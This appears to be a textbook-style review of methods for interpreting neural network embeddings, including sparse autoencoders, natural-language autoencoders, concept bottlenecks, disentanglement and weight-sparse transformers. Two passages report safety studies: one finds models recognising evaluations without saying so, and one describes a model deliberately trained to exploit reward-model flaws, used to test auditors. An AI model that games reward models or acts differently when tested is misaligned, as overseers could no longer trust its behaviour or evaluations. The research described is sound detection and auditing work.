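*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) describes a case where how well an embedding can be translated into human terms depends on the task. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, passages that never named the language they were written in. For a Spanish passage, they found one direction associated with the word "Spanish" and another with "French", then swapped the amounts of the two in the embeddings.

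| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages? (It contains one French sentence.) | yes | yes |

"Spanish" was about equally easy to read from the embeddings in all these tasks, so reading alone would not have revealed the difference. The pattern held across eight passages.

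The model still uses the language in the last two rows, since it continues in Spanish. Suppose that an embedding is (3, 1, 3), where the first coordinate is the "Spanish" direction, the second is the "French" direction, and the third is some other property that is high for Spanish text. Swapping the first two gives (1, 3, 3). A later layer that compares those two coordinates will treat the passage as French, while one that uses the third will be unaffected. A failed edit therefore shows only that the task doesn't depend on the edited directions.

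A successful edit can also be misleading. A large change may move the embedding to a point that no ordinary input produces, and the output may change because the edit disrupted the network. Researchers can check for this by comparing the result with those of random edits of the same size.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs a property that someone chose beforehand. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own list of directions, usually a much longer list than the embedding has dimensions, to allow for superposition. It processes an embedding h in three steps:

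1. Encode: compute a score for every direction in the dictionary, a = Wh + b.
2. Keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero, which gives z.
3. Reconstruct: add up the chosen directions, each multiplied by its score, which gives ĥ = Dz + c.

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Older versions keep all positive scores in the second step and penalize their sum, which pushes most of them to zero.

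In large models, the dictionaries always leave some reconstruction error, and even a small error can remove everything that a particular output depends on. For example, suppose an autoencoder has a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and keeps only the one with the highest dot product (k = 1). The embedding (0.9, 0.2) has dot products of 0.9, −0.28 and −0.62 with them, so the autoencoder reconstructs it as (0.9, 0), which preserves 95% of its squared length. But if a word's logit is ten times the second coordinate, the logit drops from 2 to 0, and the word's probability against a single alternative with a logit of 0 drops from 0.88 to 0.5.

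The directions are often easy to describe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 32,000 directions on one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. One direction activated on adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes", and another on percent signs. An automatic procedure wrote a description of each direction and tested how well the description identified the texts that activate it. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, and a quarter scored below 0.62.

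Paulo and Belrose tested whether such a dictionary is the network's own list of features. They trained two autoencoders on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. The features come in no particular order, so the researchers paired them one to one between the two autoencoders to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once using the encoding weights and once using the reconstructing weights, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

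Autoencoders from two training runs shared only 42% of their features. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, each with a dictionary of 131,000 directions, shared 30% of their features.

Some unshared features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its closest available match in the other run responded to fragments of words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. On average, though, features shared by more runs had better descriptions.

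The overlap also depends on how researchers build the dictionary. It fell when they made the dictionary larger or kept more features active, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the older penalty agreed more, and earlier studies of smaller ones found that over 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the embedding space rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses. Two different sets of directions can reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well, so a dictionary isn't wrong just because another one differs from it.

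### Descriptions in ordinary language

Someone still has to work out what each feature in a dictionary means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of scores with a few paragraphs of English. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives a single embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second copy, the reconstructor, computes an embedding from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the original embedding, and trains the reconstructor to recover it more accurately.

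That goal doesn't require readable text. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written, and penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from its starting point. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is probably in the ordinary meaning of the text.

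They measure quality by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average embedding. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions therefore leave out 20% to 40% of the variance.

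To test whether the descriptions relate to behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the next line with "rabbit", and the description of the embedding between the two lines already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They computed an embedding from each version and added the scaled difference to the model's own embedding. The model switched to rhymes such as "mouse" and "house" only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the original embedding with the one computed from the edited description didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the plan for the rhyme.

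The descriptions have also helped researchers find flawed training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before any plausible clue in the question. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples.

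Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that a model recognises when it is being tested. The team sampled 50 embeddings from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of their descriptions referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's written answers never mentioned a test. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. No one can directly check whether these descriptions are true, but they mentioned evaluations more often when the researchers shifted the embeddings along a direction associated with being tested, and less often when they shifted them the opposite way.

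A harder test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had been trained on text claiming that reward models give such recipes higher scores. A language model acting as an auditor had to discover the reason for these habits. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, auditors that could read the descriptions but not the training data succeeded in 12% of runs, while those that could only talk to the model or use a sparse autoencoder almost never did. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

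The verbalizer in that test started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had the same background knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things that the embedding doesn't contain. Some of the successes may therefore come from the verbalizer's background knowledge rather than from the embedding.

It also invents details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle the text never mentioned. The Decoder reports that about 64% of claims about general topics were correct, but only 24% of specific ones, such as quotations and numbers. Training did little to reduce the errors. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors reliably. The researchers advise readers to read the descriptions for themes and to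 trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

### The part that words can express

Gurnee and colleagues ask which part of an embedding a model could put into words. Their method measures how a small change in an embedding h changes the final-layer vectors at the same position and at every later one. These rates of change, one for each pair of coordinates, form a table called the Jacobian. For each layer, the researchers average the Jacobian over positions in 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. If w is the readout row for a word, then wJ is the direction in which moving h raises that word's logit fastest, averaged over texts and over present and future positions.

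Suppose that the readout row for "seven" is (0, 1) and that later layers, on average, add three times the first coordinate to the second, so that

w = (0, 1), J = [1 0; 3 1], wJ = (3, 1).

Applying the readout directly to the embedding (2, 0) gives "seven" a logit of 0. Applying wJ instead gives a logit of 6, because wJ accounts for what later layers usually do with the first coordinate.

A representation is verbalizable if it makes the model more likely to produce a particular word when there is occasion to. This effect is averaged over many texts, because a direction might lead to a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. Each token in the vocabulary has one such direction, but only about 25 are noticeably active at a time. The verbalizable part of an embedding is its best approximation as a sum of a small number of these directions with positive weights. Across the layers tested,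 this part accounted for at most 10% of the variance.

This small part has a large effect on some tasks. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without naming it. The "spider" direction was active in the middle layers, and swapping it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers then built a direction for each unstated step in 90 such questions without using their method, by averaging embeddings from different prompts that implied the same thing. They split each direction into a verbalizable part and a remainder, and swapped each part separately:

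| Part swapped | Share of questions where the answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Verbalizable part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the verbalizable part held fixed | 6% |

The remainder contained most of the variance. The last row suggests that much of its effect comes from later layers converting it into verbalizable form. In a similar test where the model had to name an item it had chosen, swapping the verbalizable part put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

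Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output, to see what the model could do without them. Sentiment classification, judging grammar and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell close to zero under the strongest version of the removal, and translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified smaller model. Performance on mathematics fell less when the model could write out its steps, perhaps because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

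Much of the processing behind grammar, routine text continuation and simple recall lies outside the part of the embedding that can be translated into words. For example, when the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke them in about the right place, although no word for a number was active in the embeddings. Number words became active when the researchers asked how long the lines were. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties in the embeddings changed the model's answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap didn't move the line breaks.

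However, "outside" may sometimes only mean that the method missed something. It has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to express. It also gives mostly meaningless results in the first third of the layers, and swaps of small numbers often fail. Most of the tests used Anthropic's models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

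### Words and their roles

A list of active words leaves out how the words fit together. So does the average of their vectors, which is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) test a formula that includes this information by combining each word with its role in the sentence.

Take "cats chase dogs", leave out the verb, and let "cats" be (2, 1) and "dogs" be (1, 3). Let the role of subject be (1, 1) and the role of object (1, −1). To combine a word with a role, one multiplies every entry of the first by every entry of the second, an operation called the tensor product:

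cats as subject: (2, 2, 1, 1)
dogs as object: (1, −1, 3, −3)
sum: (3, 1, 4, −2)

The opposite sentence gives (3, −1, 4, 2). No single coordinate of either sum stands for a word or a role. But averaging the first two numbers of (3, 1, 4, −2), and then the last two, gives (2, 1), the vector for the subject, "cats". Replacing the subject with "birds", at (0, 2), means subtracting (2, 2, 1, 1) and adding (0, 0, 2, 2). This gives (1, −1, 5, −1). Every number has changed, but the object is still "dogs".

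McCoy and colleagues approximate a network's embedding by

h ≈ W(Σ word ⊗ role) + b,

where ⊗ is the tensor product. They decide which roles to use and then fit the word vectors, role vectors, W and b to the network's embeddings. Finally, they put the results of the formula into the network in place of its own embeddings and see whether it still gives the right answers.

They began with small networks trained to reverse lists of letters. When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, all ten networks gave the correct output at least 99.98% of the time with the substitute embeddings. A version that gave every letter the same role failed for these networks but worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. Whether the formula fits therefore depends on the network and the choice of roles.

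McCoy and colleagues ran their main test on GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, using six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what a short program returns, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. They replaced the embeddings of the whole input at every layer with approximations, except for text that was the same in every example. With roles suited to each task, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36% of its normal level. They got the best approximation by assuming that each token's embedding contains the earlier words and their roles as well as its own word and role.

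The researchers also edited parts of the model's own embeddings. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model answered as if the input itself had changed in 90.3% of cases on average. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject worked 98% of the time, and moving a phrase such as "near the gardener" worked 89% of the time. Editing a word's own embedding was nearly enough to change that word, but moving a word usually required edits to the embeddings of other tokens too, so information about structure is spread across more tokens.

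To check that the formula doesn't just store a separate vector for each combination of word and role, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations, such as the letter C in third place, while fitting it. The formula still predicted the embeddings of most withheld combinations well enough to beat a strong guessing strategy, though not in the arithmetic task.

The study also found that the formula's approximations were easier to decode than the embeddings themselves. The team trained a separate decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from the embedding of the full stop at the end. It got 71% of sentences exactly right from embeddings in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the formula's approximations of those embeddings, even though it had never seen the approximations in training. McCoy and colleagues think that the model uses the word-and-role structure only approximately. The deviations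 that the formula removes could be noise or useful shades of meaning.

This method depends more on human knowledge than the others. The researchers wrote the inputs from templates, knew the structure of each one, and supplied the words and roles to the formula. They showed that a description in human terms can replace the embedding on these tasks, but the method doesn't by itself find the right description for an unfamiliar embedding.

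### How much of the effect survives

The best measure of a translation is how much of the embedding's effect on behaviour it preserves. Probes don't measure this without an edit, and Paulo and Belrose compared the features in their dictionaries rather than what the network does with the reconstructions. For the other methods, the closest results are

| Translation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Description in English | edit the description to change a rhyme | works about 50% of the time |
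| Verbalizable part | swap the unstated step in a question | works 61% of the time |
| Words and roles | edit one part of the input's structure | works 90% of the time |
| Words and roles | replace the input's embeddings entirely | accuracy within 2.36% of normal |

These numbers can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, tasks and definitions of success differ. The first three rows also report weaker tests than the last one, because the researchers added a difference to the original embedding, which left everything the translation had missed for later layers to use. Only in the last row did researchers remove what the translation had missed, and only for tasks whose structure they already knew.

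The share of variance is a poor substitute for these tests. The English descriptions preserve 60% to 80% of the variance, yet edits to them often fail. The verbalizable part accounts for less than 10% of the variance and still largely controls the answers to some questions.

A fairer comparison would replace the same embeddings in the same model with each translation and measure the prediction loss on ordinary text. If the loss is normally 2, rises to 6 with an average embedding in place of the real one, and is 2.4 with the translation, the translation recovers 90% of the difference. But a translation with a high score could still have serious gaps. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active word directions, the model lost most of its ability to answer questions with an unstated step, yet most of its next-token predictions on ordinary text changed little.

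## Can training make embeddings comprehensible, and at what cost?

The translations above begin after training. Since the loss shapes the embedding, researchers have also tried to train networks that are easier to understand, by adding a term to the loss or restricting the weights.

### Named concepts

The most direct method is to decide in advance what each coordinate should mean. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took a list of concepts that experts use, gave one layer exactly one unit per concept and trained each unit to predict its concept. The rest of the network receives only these scores. The loss is

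L = L_task + λ Σⱼ L_concept j,

where λ sets how much the concepts count compared with the task. One network graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. Another identified 200 species of bird from 112 concepts such as wing colour. In joint training, the whole network minimises both terms at once. In independent training, the layers after the concepts learn from the true concept values instead of the network's own scores.

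| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 0.44 | 17.5% |
| Concepts, joint training | 0.42 | 19.9% |
| Concepts, independent training | 0.44 | 24.0% |

Using the concepts therefore did not worsen predictions on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between 2.4 and 6.5 percentage points. The concept units mispredicted about 3% of the birds' attributes, while linear probes on the ordinary network mispredicted about 9%.

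A user can also correct a score and see how the answer changes. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error in the arthritis grades from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well a doctor would do. Correcting concepts also failed when λ was too small, and at λ = 0.01 it made the grades slightly worse.

The method needs concept labels for the training images. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), networks trained to match images with text have since made these labels unnecessary.

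### What else a concept score can carry

The concept loss requires each unit to predict its concept, but it doesn't stop the unit from carrying other information. Suppose a network gives "striped" a score of 0.9 for zebras and 0.8 for tigers. Both scores indicate stripes, but the next layer can use the difference to tell the two animals apart. If zebras and tigers are equally common, scoring tigers 0.8 instead of 0.9 raises the average concept loss by only 0.06, but it can lower the task loss by up to 0.69 if no other concept separates them. Unless λ is large, joint training therefore rewards the network for encoding the species in the exact value of the score.

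Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* using three independent yes-or-no concepts. The correct answer was yes if at least two of them held. The true values of two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875. A jointly trained network with units for only those two reached 0.999, so its scores must have carried information about the third.

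Leakage also occurs when the concept units are trained independently of the task. Mahinpei and colleagues trained two units to detect the handwritten digits 4 and 5, using images that contained neither. The correct score was always zero, so the concepts carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network used the two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, and that distance varies with the shape of the digit.

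Margeloiu (2021) reported in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that the concepts these models learned didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A high score for "bone spurs" may therefore raise the predicted arthritis grade for reasons unrelated to bone spurs.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the decimals. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding lowered accuracy to about 50% on tasks where the concepts were uninformative by design, as it should. But rounding is only a partial solution, because many yes-or-no answers together can still carry a lot of detail. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts carried more information about digit images than one might expect.

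### Remove the leak or use it?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty for leakage. For a yes-or-no concept, they penalise the squared distance between the unit's activation and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Zebras and tigers would both have the target 3 for "striped", so if their activations differ, at least one of them is penalised.

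Leakage was measured by withholding some properties from the list of concepts and training classifiers to recover them from the embedding. The leakage figures below are the share of uncertainty about these properties that the embedding removes, beyond what the concepts already reveal. The task on MPI3D, a set of object images with known properties, was to name the object's shape.

| Penalty | Leakage, MPI3D | Accuracy, MPI3D | Leakage, birds | Accuracy, birds |
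|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Weak | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the listed concepts provide little information about shape, so nearly all the accuracy of the ordinary concept bottleneck came from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that their method's drop in accuracy shouldn't count against it, because the lost accuracy never came from the concepts. The bird concepts are more informative, and removing some of the leakage reduced accuracy only slightly.

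*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a network without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper proposes allowing leakage but keeping it separate from the concepts by adding a second task loss, computed with the network's concept scores replaced by the true values. This loss rewards the network for relying on the concept units for the concepts and using the rest of the embedding only for information the concepts don't cover.

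He tested this on birds with only 22 concepts, plus 500 units with no assigned meaning. The network identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained network with only the 22 concepts, and it predicted the concepts about equally well. It also used them similarly. For each species, the two networks shared an average of 4.3 of the five units with the largest readout weights. Two leak-free networks with different random seeds shared 4.5, while a network with the 500 extra units but without the second loss shared only 2.0.

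The named part of the embedding therefore still works as intended, but the extra 26 points of accuracy depend on unnamed information. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts only partly explain such a network's answers, but replies that no concept model can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. That seems too strong, because a network that receives only rounded concepts computes its answer from them alone, even if that answer is poor.

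### One factor per coordinate

Disentanglement methods try to give each coordinate one meaning without starting from a list of concepts. They assume that a few independent factors, such as an object's size and position, produce the images, and they aim for an embedding in which changing one factor changes only one coordinate.

The best-known method, the beta-VAE, is a modified autoencoder. For each coordinate j, the encoder computes a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, and the decoder receives a random number drawn from that bell curve. The loss is

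L = reconstruction error + β Σⱼ ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

The second term is zero for a coordinate that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image, but such a coordinate carries no information. A coordinate with a mean of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.82β to the loss. With β = 1, using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than 0.82, and with β = 4 the reduction must exceed 3.27. A higher β therefore pushes the coordinates towards independent bell curves, but the reconstruction loses detail.

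Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no unsupervised method can recover the separate factors behind arbitrary data. Let a and b be two independent factors, each with a standard bell-curve distribution. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution, although each depends on both factors. A generator that uses this mixed pair can produce the same images, with the same frequencies, as one that uses a and b. The images therefore can't show which pair generated them, so a method that correctly finds a and b in one case must give the wrong answer in the other.

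The theorem also applies to factors that don't follow a bell curve. If two independent factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can replace each value with the value at the same percentile of a bell curve, mix the two as before and convert back. For example, 0.5 and 0.84 become 0 and 1, mixing turns these into 0.71 and −0.71, and converting back gives 0.76 and 0.24. The new pair is also independent and evenly spread, and each new number depends on both originals.

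Extra assumptions can rule out the mixed pair. If the factors combine only linearly and don't follow bell curves, then independence is enough to find them. For example, two evenly spread factors fill a square. Rotating it by 45° gives a diamond, where one coordinate can reach its extreme value only if the other is at its midpoint, so the rotated coordinates are no longer independent. The percentile trick keeps the mixed coordinates independent only because it isn't linear. Training can also use pairs of images that differ in a single factor. Changing the factor a alone changes both mixed coordinates, so requiring that only one coordinate change rules out the mixed pair. Locatello and colleagues also suggest using the order of frames in a video, or letting the learner interact with what it sees.

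Real images might have enough structure for the methods to work without such help, so the team also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Measures that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, didn't reliably identify the runs with high scores. Higher scores also didn't reliably reduce the number of examples that later classifiers needed, although this might change with methods that disentangle more consistently.

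### Fewer connections

A limit on the number of connections also favours some coordinates over others. In the earlier example with size and danger, the readout for "flee" had one nonzero weight before the rotation and two after it. A network limited to one connection has to use the original coordinates.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. The researchers also kept only about one activation in four.

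To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string.

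Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. In ten tokens, a single bracket gives 0.1 and a nested pair gives 0.2, so the model answers both correctly. But a nested pair in 40 tokens gives only 0.05, so the model closes just one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size is, because nobody had used these failures to find the circuit.

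Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. When the total number of weights is fixed, removing more connections shrinks the circuits but makes predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

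Even in these models, more complex tasks use units that also do other things. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so explaining everything they do would be much harder than explaining this one task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. It tests the same coding model and another trained on simple stories, so it doesn't show whether the method works at a larger scale.

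### Human similarities

Instead of giving coordinates a meaning, training can try to make a network judge similarity as people do. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) pursues this for vision networks. The odd-one-out judgments described earlier could supply a suitable loss. If people say that a car doesn't belong with a cat and a dog, the network should give the pair of animals the highest similarity s:

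L = −log [exp(s(cat, dog)) / (exp(s(cat, dog)) + exp(s(cat, car)) + exp(s(dog, car)))]

If the similarities are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the network gives the human answer a probability of 0.45. Training then moves the cat and the dog closer together and the car away from both.

Such a loss can make it easier to understand why two images are neighbours. Like word2vec's loss, it leaves the coordinates free to rotate, so it doesn't give them meanings. It also doesn't identify the property that the cat and the dog share. Training on eight coarse classes showed that a network's similarities can move closer to people's even without human judgments in the loss.

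### Layers derived from compression

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) derives the network from an objective for the embedding. It argues that a good embedding compresses the data into a simple structure, and that each layer of a network can be understood as one step of an algorithm that improves the compression.

A simple case shows how an algorithm becomes a layer. Suppose we want to describe an input x as a sum of a few directions, the columns of a matrix D, with amounts z that can't be negative. A suitable objective is

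½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ,

which penalises both the error and the total amount. One step of size η towards a lower value is

z ← ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) − ηλ).

This is a weighted sum plus a constant, passed through a ReLU, as in an ordinary layer. With one direction of length 1, λ = 0.1, η = 1 and z starting at zero, an input of 1 gives 0.9 and an input of 0.05 gives 0. The layer has a clear purpose, which is to keep strong signals and drop weak ones.

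The book derives a transformer called CRATE in this way and describes it as "white-box". The derivation explains the form of the layers but not what the directions in D mean, because training still chooses those directions. A claim that people can understand CRATE's embeddings therefore needs the same kind of evidence as it would for any other network, such as features people can name and edits with predictable effects.

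### Better scores without better embeddings

Every method here relies on some measure of success, which can improve while information moves somewhere the measure doesn't cover. Concept whitening, for example, aligns each concept with its own axis and makes the axes uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a network on handwritten digits. It met all three of the method's purity criteria, yet they could still predict each concept from the parts of the embedding assigned to the others. One reason is that the criteria used a single summary number for each concept, while the later layers received many. Another is that uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. If x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, x² is uncorrelated with x, although x determines it completely.

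Something similar happened in the disentanglement study. Most of the methods penalise dependence between the random samples that the decoder receives, but people use the means as the embedding. As Locatello and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the samples generally became less correlated while the means became more correlated. Noise can produce this result. If two means have variances of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8, adding independent noise with a variance of 0.8 to each gives samples with a correlation of only 0.16.

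A network can also reach its answer without using the part that researchers measure. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of concept model by how much more information about the answer their concept scores contain than the true concepts do. The energy-based model scored 0.002, while the worst scored 0.108. But the energy-based model predicts its answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the low score doesn't show how it reaches the answer. When Almudévar and colleagues examined the whole embedding of such a model on pictures of simple shapes, they found that the embedding removed 47% of the uncertainty about the withheld properties, about as much as a network trained without concepts.

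Their test covers more of the embedding, but works only for properties that someone has thought to withhold and label. For real tasks, where nobody has a full list of these properties, they suggest using CKA to measure how closely the embedding's similarities match those of the concept labels. Across five datasets, this measure tracked leakage well, with absolute rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.95. They propose using it to choose the penalty's strength. Rewarding a high CKA directly during training might raise it without removing the leak.
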